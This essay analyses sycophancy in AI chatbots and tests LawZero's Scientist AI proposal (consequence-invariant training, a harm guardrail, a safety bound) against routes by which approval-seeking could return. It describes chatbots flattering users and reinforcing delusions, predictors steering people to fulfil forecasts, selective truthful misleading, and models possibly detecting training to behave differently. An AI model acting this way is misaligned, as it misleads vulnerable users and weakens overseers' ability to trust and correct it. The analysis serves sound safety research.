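Suppose a man writes that he has found a formula that overturns modern physics, and that his friends think he is ill.

A text predictor continues a message the way similar writing usually continues, so its reply depends on the kind of document the message resembles and hardly at all on the formula in it. If the message looks like a post on a physics forum, the reply may be a curt dismissal. If it looks like the opening of an inspiring novel, the reply may come from a wise stranger who reassures the writer that people laughed at Galileo too.

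An assistant trained on approval starts from a similar mixture and shifts toward replies that people rate highly. The man will probably prefer a reply that takes his discovery seriously over one that agrees with his friends. If such ratings have enough influence in training, the assistant learns to tell him that pioneers are often misunderstood. Developers can train against this, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 with clinicians' help, and the assistant might then urge him to see a doctor instead. But ratings still shaped that reply, so its quality depends on what the raters rewarded.

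Scientist AI would record that this man made this claim on this date, then estimate whether the claim is true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before he wrote, the chance that he had made such a discovery was 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that someone in his position would send this message with a probability of 0.5 if the discovery were real and 0.001 if it were not. Bayes' rule gives

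P(true | claim) = (0.00001 × 0.5) / (0.00001 × 0.5 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 percent. His word has counted for a great deal, since it raised the probability roughly 500-fold, but the discovery remains very unlikely.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as a failure to weigh evidence properly, in which the model gives a user's assertion more weight than it deserves. It reports that models also adopt claims attributed to other sources, and that when a user contradicts an apparently reliable source, they side with the source more often than with the user. These findings suggest that sycophancy comes partly from weighing evidence poorly, which removing approval from training would not necessarily correct.

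The system can weigh the evidence wrongly when the man repeats himself. If it treats his second message as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 500 again and arrives at about 71 percent. But a convinced man will insist whether or not he is right, so the second message should barely change the odds. According to LawZero, adding "I believe" should not be enough to make the system sycophantic. That will be true only if the Predictor has learned how weak such phrases are as evidence.

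His friends' opinion that he is ill is also evidence about whether his discovery is real. Suppose friends would call a real discoverer ill 5 percent of the time and a mistaken one 20 percent of the time. Their opinion then lowers the odds that the discovery is real by a factor of four, to about 1 in 800. Whether he is ill is a separate hidden variable, because many healthy people have mistaken theories about physics.

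These answers are only as accurate as the rates used to calculate them, which the Predictor would have to learn from its data. If mistaken people sent such messages ten times less often, the 0.5 percent would become 4.8 percent, and if they sent them ten times as often, it would become 0.05 percent. Even a correct figure might be a poor reply to a frightened man who has not slept for three days, since the system is designed to give him only an accurate estimate.

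### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence-invariant training is the rule that most directly targets approval. Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor based on the effects of its deployed answers. This excludes thumbs-up ratings and predictions of whether a user will return. The rule applies to choosing checkpoints as well as updating weights, so it would also have stopped OpenAI from using return visits as one reason to choose HH, its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Developers may add later events to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

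Even a reward for accuracy could teach a system to steer people, if developers scored its forecasts by what happened after it released them. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game. A chatbot could similarly tell a user that his friends will abandon him, which might lead him to pick a fight with them and make the prediction come true.

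The Scientist AI design trains the Predictor on a fixed dataset and treats its released answers as outside interventions. The Predictor estimates how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, without assuming that it will. Suppose the chance of a quarrel is 0.2 plus half the probability the system announces. The only forecast that remains correct after its release is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In other cases, several forecasts may remain correct, and the code around the Predictor must then choose among them by stated rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

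Bengio and colleagues also give the rule a mathematical form, based on swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Training satisfies the rule if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. An invariant Predictor cannot pull the number toward +5 from both sides, because its swapped counterpart would pull it toward −5. It can still pull the number toward 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

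The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist. A pleased user and a displeased one may not be a suitable pair, because praise makes the pleased one more likely. The ban on using people's reactions is probably a more dependable safeguard against approval-seeking than symmetry.

### Withholding risky answers

The last step is a guardrail, which deals with harm that an accurate answer could still do. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code asks the Predictor how likely a designated harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer does not. It then calculates

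added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

and counts a negative result as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, α, the user receives no prediction. Suppose that telling the man "0.5 percent" would raise his chance of a breakdown from 1 percent to 2 percent. The added risk is about 0.70, so a system with α at 0.5 would withhold the answer and one with α at 1 would release it.

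Here the system does take consequences into account, but designers choose the harm and the threshold openly, and neither feeds back into training. The formula assumes that silence is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some situations need separate analysis because withholding an answer is itself risky. One example is a user who has just described a plan for suicide.

The guardrail could also check replies from another developer's chatbot. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build such a tool for existing models. A chatbot behind this guardrail could still have learned to please people. The guardrail might block the message telling a sleepless woman that she was not crazy, but it would let through extravagant praise for a dull poem because that does little harm. LawZero's first product could therefore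 reduce delusion reinforcement without preventing most everyday flattery.

A guardrail is also only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing them with other, partly independent controls.

### What the safety bound says

Training might produce a harmful Predictor by accident even if nothing rewards harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a designated harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The limit applies to the whole period of use. They prove that at every step of training

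P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose all the Predictors that random initialization could produce are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

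The proof takes only a few lines, because the overall chance is a weighted average across the bands and the chance in each band is at most the product. Showing that R_shell and C_bad are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors, the pattern they treat as a sign of intention. They expect C_bad to be modest because consequence-invariant training provides no information about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could still favor dangerous Predictors by accident, if something that does influence it happened to correlate with danger.

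Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. The search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many, but it could not prove the claim.

The wider safety case also assumes that the prior is neutral, that nobody selected the data to cause harm, and that a perfect posterior used behind the guardrail would stay within the harm limit. Checking answers one at a time does not guarantee the last of these, because many small risks can add up. Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can still rely on a weaker result, that the system becomes safe as the Predictor approaches the posterior. That result does not limit how dangerous the system might be before then.

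The argument does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor, adversarial prompts, agents built on top of the system, or interactions among Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

### Whether the bound covers delusion reinforcement

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental health chatbot with the Predictor as its guardrail. The designated harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at the start. To cause it, the Predictor would have to misjudge many replies to each of those users as safe over a long period. With 100 users and 100 critical replies each, it would have to make 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of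 −20,000.

The real cases fit this description in some ways. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages with chatbots, so a guardrail could have been triggered at many points. The definition of a dangerous Predictor also depends only on harm, so it can apply whether the errors come from a hidden goal or a habit.

But the errors in sycophancy are probably not independent. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has a general tendency to underestimate the harm of affectionate replies, and that tendency alone produces all 10,000 errors. R_shell is then at least 0.001, however many users and messages there are. Bengio and colleagues say the 1 percent is only illustrative and their theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, however, the example gives little reason to think R_shell is tiny.

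The Scientist AI proposal partly answers this concern, because errors across many answers tend to raise the training loss. A Predictor that misjudged every affectionate conversation would probably have a high loss, and further training should correct it. This works less well for a bias that affects few people. A Predictor that misjudged risk only for people like the vulnerable 2 percent in the experiments by Williams and colleagues would have a nearly normal average loss. The design requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should help if those questions cover such users.

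Delusions can also develop too quickly for the argument to apply, as the San Francisco case suggests. A few mistaken safety judgments might be enough to let a delusion develop, and a fairly good Predictor could make them by chance. Designers could define the harm as one person developing a delusion, but then dangerous Predictors would no longer be rare.

Another difficulty is that the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the training data contain little about how chatbots affect people who are losing touch with reality, even an ideal posterior may underestimate the risk, and a Predictor that made the same error would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

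The bound therefore applies better to a sustained pattern of harm across many users than to the harm in most individual cases. One person's protection would depend mainly on whether the Predictor was accurate about that person's claims and state of mind, and experiments would have to test that accuracy.

### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished method for sorting sources into facts and communication acts. This gap is serious because the whole defense against imitation depends on that sorting. If a program labeled a wellness site's claims as proven facts, the defense would fail for those claims. The paper also leaves open how to approximate the posterior efficiently and with well-calibrated uncertainty.

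In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, with plans to test each component at increasing scale. In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers blanked out part of an existing language model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model read one sentence in a passage. They then asked the model which sentence was affected. Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could all identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes blank out activity during training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. The result is relevant to whether models could behave differently in training, but the experiment does not test whether a Predictor avoids flattery.

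Bengio and colleagues propose two tests for a trained Predictor. Researchers could ask it whether a claim is true and, separately, whether a certain person would assert it, then check that it distinguishes the two. They could also rephrase or translate a statement and see whether its probability changes. An additional test for sycophancy would be to present the same claim with and without a user who badly wants it to be true, then check whether the user's statement, treated as evidence, justifies any change in the probability.

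These tests need a working system, and LawZero is small. Patriquin reports that in July 2026 it had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be. That month, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. Wiblin puts LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million and says a full frontier-scale model would cost billions.

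## Ways approval-seeking could return without a reward

Bengio's proposal assumes that a system will not learn to please people if nobody rewards it for doing so. But approval-seeking could enter through the training text, repeated retraining, the choice of which version to release, or the software around the Predictor. Any of these would count against the proposal if it could happen even when developers followed all of Bengio's rules. Otherwise, it would only show why the rules are needed.

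### Continuing a flattering conversation

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which people write text and developers collect and filter it. The model takes a prompt as words the camera has already recorded and predicts what comes next. The prompt can therefore convey what someone wrote, but not whether it was true.

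When GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), it wrote that no single solution exists, as most essays with that title probably would. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model wrote a report that claimed to contain a full solution. The label changed the kind of document the model predicted, but didn't ensure that the solution would work.

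Flattery can arise in the same way. If a user has shared a poem and received two lavish compliments, a third is the likely continuation. Base models already tend to adopt a user's opinions. The growing amount of chatbot text online could make this worse, because a predictor that recognizes a conversation as one with a chatbot will continue it as a chatbot would, including any flattery the chatbot learned from approval training. In one test, GPT-3.5 ended an article it wrote about the future of AI by saying that an AI writer had written it, although its assistant training may have influenced that line.

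A company could also get this result deliberately by labeling text. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model is equivalent to a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the earlier example, approval training multiplied the weight on agreeing answers by 7.4, which raised agreement from 30 to 76 percent. A model trained only to predict text would change by the same amount if popular replies in its training text carried a label, agreeing replies were 7.4 times as likely to have the label as other replies, and the company put the label in every prompt.

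Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that training on human feedback leaves the model a predictor and only changes the kind of author it predicts. If so, the reward might not determine which author the model imitates, because a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful could earn the same score.

Bengio's answer of recording a compliment only as something a person said depends on correct labeling. The mathematics of Bengio and colleagues treats a factual observation as certain, so the ideal Predictor gives it a probability of 1. If the labeling program labels a customer's testimonial as a fact, contrary testimony cannot lower that probability.

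Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare. They propose checks for suspicious records and more abstention where the data are doubtful. Treating most text as claims by default also helps, because calling a true statement a claim does much less damage than calling a false one a fact. Systematic errors would be harder to handle. For instance, an existing chat model used for labeling might label whatever people stated confidently as fact. Adding the source and date does not remove the problem, because these labels can also be wrong or forged.

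Approval-seeking could also return through the questions put to the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor would keep the predictive abilities of a language model, because software could recover ordinary next-word prediction by querying it about possible continuations. A company could then build a flattering text predictor from an honest Predictor by asking only what a devoted friend would say. Imitation therefore does not undermine the proposal as long as the labels are sound and the software queries the Predictor about what is true.

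### Learning from people the predictions have changed

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A version of their simplest model shows how retraining can reinforce this effect. Suppose 70 percent of a group of unhappy employees would quit within a year, and a system tells them how likely they are to quit. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the true rate by 0.2 points. A system trained on old data forecasts 70 percent, and 74 percent quit. After retraining, it forecasts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent quit. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75 percent, where it matches the outcome.

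Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable. It does not give the smallest possible error, however:

| Forecast | Employees who quit | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The second forecast is too high, but its error is lower because it makes people's behavior more predictable. Repeated retraining settles on the accurate forecast, but choosing the system with the lowest error after release favors the one that is too high.

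Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that stable points are also reached by a broad class of continuously learning methods, those whose average error becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

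*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning systems would discover how to make people more predictable. It describes a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its users like, or by changing their interests and driving away those who are hard to predict.

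Krueger and colleagues began with a much simpler task, in which a system predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for the second made the first easier to predict on the next step. Systems trained in the ordinary way did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then trained many systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the groups were large, the systems often learned to guess above 0.5 for the second number, although they were scored only on prediction error and nobody had rewarded them for influencing anything.

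In a simulated news service with 20 systems, the copying step made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Only systems that were more than 60 percent accurate showed this extra effect, so stronger predictors may be more prone to it. But Krueger and colleagues designed the simulated users to be easy to influence, so the experiment does not show how much real readers would change.

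In another test, which involved no copying, a simple reinforcement learner was supposed to maximize only its immediate reward, but in three of five runs it kept choosing the action that led to more reward later. It was learning from situations that its own earlier actions had created, so the benefit of an earlier choice appeared to come from the current one.

Hubinger and colleagues describe how a model searching for accurate forecasts could end up choosing pleasing ones. People are unlikely to carry out a plan that is forecast to end in disaster, so a forecast that needs their cooperation to come true has to appeal to them. A predictor that aimed to be accurate over time might also try to influence how often people consulted it and what they asked, which would amount to seeking engagement without having been rewarded for it. Hubinger and colleagues present this behavior as a possibility,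 because training on historical data neither rewards nor penalizes a model for considering its own influence, so what it does after release depends on how it generalizes.

Bengio's design addresses this by training on fixed data and treating released answers as outside interventions. In the employment example, no outcome from the current release would reach the training process, so the Predictor could not learn that announcing 83 percent reduces its error. Bengio and colleagues also suggest separate training objectives for explaining the past and predicting the future. The system could use what it learned from past records to make forecasts, but forecast errors could not change its explanations of the past. They would also include simple examples of self-fulfilling predictions in the training data.

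The design still permits drift from one training run to the next, because each new dataset may include events that the previous Predictor influenced. The employment forecast could move from 70 to 75 percent even if every run followed the rules. Perdomo and colleagues analyze this kind of retraining.

The Predictor might also treat repetitions of its own answers as independent evidence. If it tells people that a remedy probably works and thousands repeat this online, the next version might count each post as separate support for the claim. Bengio's mathematical model can represent the influence of earlier answers, but the system would need data on which writers had seen them. Retraining can therefore reinforce errors even when developers follow the rules. Those errors need not please anyone, so this problem weakens the argument that the Predictor will be accurate more than the argument that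 it won't seek approval.

### Releasing the version people return to

A company can also introduce approval-seeking by choosing which version to release. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a Predictor without rewarding approval. All are equally accurate on average, but they make different mistakes, and some give users' own claims slightly too much credit. If the company releases the version with the highest user retention, it may choose one of these.

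If agreeableness has a correlation of 0.5 with retention, and both follow a bell curve across the versions, the expected result is

agreeableness of the winner = 0.5 × 1.87 ≈ 0.93 standard deviations above average

The figure 1.87 is the average position of the highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve. A version 0.93 standard deviations above the mean is more agreeable than about 82 percent of versions. The effect increases slowly with the number of candidates:

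| Versions compared | Retention of the winner, in standard deviations | Agreeableness of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Repeated selection has a much larger effect. If the company built each new set of 20 from the last winner, with the same variety and correlation, ten releases would add about 9.3 standard deviations. The correlation is invented for illustration and could differ widely between products, since users might stay with a research tool because it is accurate and with a companionship app because it is agreeable.

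Selection would also weaken Bengio's safety bound. Choosing one of 20 versions can make a trait at most 20 times as common. Ten such choices, each building on the last, could make it up to 20^10, or about 10 trillion, times as common. That is only an upper limit, but repeated selection could make a very rare fault common.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing versions by accuracy can also be risky if the company measures accuracy after release. The researchers tried to remove a system's incentive to change its environment by rotating systems among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its earlier changes. This worked well in the simplest tests but failed in the simulated news service. Bengio's stricter rule, which also forbids choosing versions by their errors in deployment, therefore seems safer than trying to correct the measurements.

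Enforcing the rule is harder. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal condition on training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". Two companies could release identical networks, one chosen for its accuracy on old records and the other for user retention, and no test of the networks could reveal the difference. An inspector would need records of every candidate network, the tests the company ran on users, and the company's reasons for its choice. Reporters learned how OpenAI chose its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because employees told them.

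Bengio does not expect technical methods to be enough. He told Wiblin that countries should agree to develop advanced AI safely, perhaps using Scientist AI or another method with strong assurances. Such an agreement could prevent approval-seeking only if inspectors had access to ordinary product decisions as well as training runs.

Even if Bengio's rule stopped every developer from selecting for approval, the market could still do so through customers' choices. Suppose ten companies sell Predictors, and most people choose the one whose mistakes happen to flatter them. The other nine companies may go out of business or adopt the winning company's methods.

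### Choosing which truths to tell

The Predictor returns probabilities, so a conversational product needs other software to decide what to ask it, which answers to pass on and how to word them. If an ordinary chat model makes these choices, it may make them sycophantically, and it could mislead people without saying anything false.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. In one version, the chatbot has several true pieces of information and reports the one that most strengthens the user's current opinion. This version represents a product that draws its facts from reliable documents but was rewarded in training for engagement and approval.

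In the simulations, delusional spirals became more common as a truthful chatbot became more sycophantic, even though chance determines which facts are available and might have outweighed the chatbot's influence. The increase was significant even when the model's measure of sycophancy was only 0.1. Truthful chatbots caused fewer spirals than chatbots that invented information, even when the chatbots that invented information were not sycophantic.

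A simplified example shows how true statements can mislead. Suppose a man thinks his new physics formula has a 10 percent chance of being correct, but it is wrong. On each turn, the chatbot chooses one of four true facts to tell him. Because the formula is wrong, each fact has a 40 percent chance of seeming to support it. If the formula were correct, that chance would be 60 percent. If the chatbot picks at random, the man's estimate will typically fall to about 5 percent after ten turns.

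Suppose the chatbot reports a supporting fact whenever it has one, which happens on 87 percent of turns. The man assumes the facts are a fair sample, so he multiplies his odds by 1.5 for each supporting one. After ten turns his estimate will typically be about 69 percent, although every statement was true. If he knew how the chatbot chose its facts, he should multiply his odds by only 1.12 for each supporting one.

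Bengio's guardrail might not detect this pattern if it checks each answer separately. Suppose every supporting fact adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a breakdown, and the guardrail blocks only answers that add 0.5 or more. Ten such facts in separate answers would all pass, but together they would raise the risk from 1 percent to about 17 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for the system to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work. A budget of 0.5 for the whole conversation would allow only one of these facts.

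Bengio and colleagues also require the software to choose outputs by explicit criteria that people can audit. Their examples include calibration and estimated harm, but the requirement does not expressly exclude user satisfaction, so a company could openly instruct its software to choose the true statement that a user would like most.

Under a better rule, the software would use the Predictor to forecast what the user would believe after reading each possible reply, then choose the reply that brought this belief closest to the Predictor's own estimate. In the physics example, this would exclude a one-sided selection of facts. The software would still rely on forecasts of the user's reaction, so auditors would need to check that it used them only for this purpose.

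A chatbot could mislead people by telling them only selected truths. This is a serious objection to assuming that an honest Predictor will make an honest chatbot, though it does not refute Bengio's argument about the Predictor itself. The chatbot also needs a rule for giving people a fair picture, and an audit requirement alone does not provide one.

### An agent that tries to satisfy the user

In an April 2026 interview, Bengio told Wiblin how an honest Predictor could become the basis for an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The software would ask how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to decide what to do. A simple version would choose the action with the highest value of

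P(the user's goal and the safety goal are both achieved | context, action)

Similarly, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always makes the move it rates highest, and the goal comes from how people use the ratings.

If the user's goal is satisfaction, this agent may flatter people deliberately. Suppose a flattering reply has a 90 percent chance of satisfying the user and a 98 percent chance of causing no serious harm, while an honest reply has chances of 60 and 99.5 percent. If satisfaction and safety are independent, the flattering reply has about an 88 percent chance of achieving both and the honest reply about 60 percent, so the agent chooses flattery.

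This would be approval-seeking in the strongest sense, and a more accurate Predictor would make the agent better at it. A safety goal could rule out replies likely to cause a breakdown, but it would still allow most flattery.

Choosing the highest-rated action also makes the Predictor's errors more dangerous. Suppose 100 possible replies each have a 60 percent chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 72.5 percent, although the chosen reply still has a 60 percent chance. If the errors concern safety, the agent will tend to choose replies whose danger the Predictor has underestimated. Bengio's safety argument relies on harmful errors rarely forming a coordinated pattern, but an agent that searches for the best score could create such a pattern by selecting for those errors.

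An explicit goal is still easier to oversee than a hidden one, because a reviewer can read it and the company can change it without retraining the Predictor. Researchers can replace "the user is satisfied" with "the user has an accurate view of the evidence" and check whether the replies change. OpenAI had no such instruction to inspect when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

Scientist AI may also let designers choose a better goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a problem raised by Christiano and colleagues, in which a system plans to make people look happy on camera instead of making them happy. A thumbs-up is a similarly incomplete measure of whether advice helped. Bengio's agent could aim to solve the user's problem, because the Predictor is supposed to estimate facts as well as what people will say. But a company might still choose user satisfaction as the goal, because it is easier to measure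 than whether someone's life has improved.

Users can also ask for reassurance, so policing the company's goal would not cover every case. A user who asks for encouragement to stop taking medication may not intend any harm, but the agent would still need a safety goal that took precedence over the request.

The clearest way an honest Predictor could lead to approval-seeking is through its use as an agent. The published proof covers only the Predictor, although Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can provide safety guarantees for an agent. He has also described modifying the Predictor's training so that it can be used as an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that training it on feedback from its own interactions would restore the pressure their design is meant to remove. If that feedback included user satisfaction, the company would again be training on approval.
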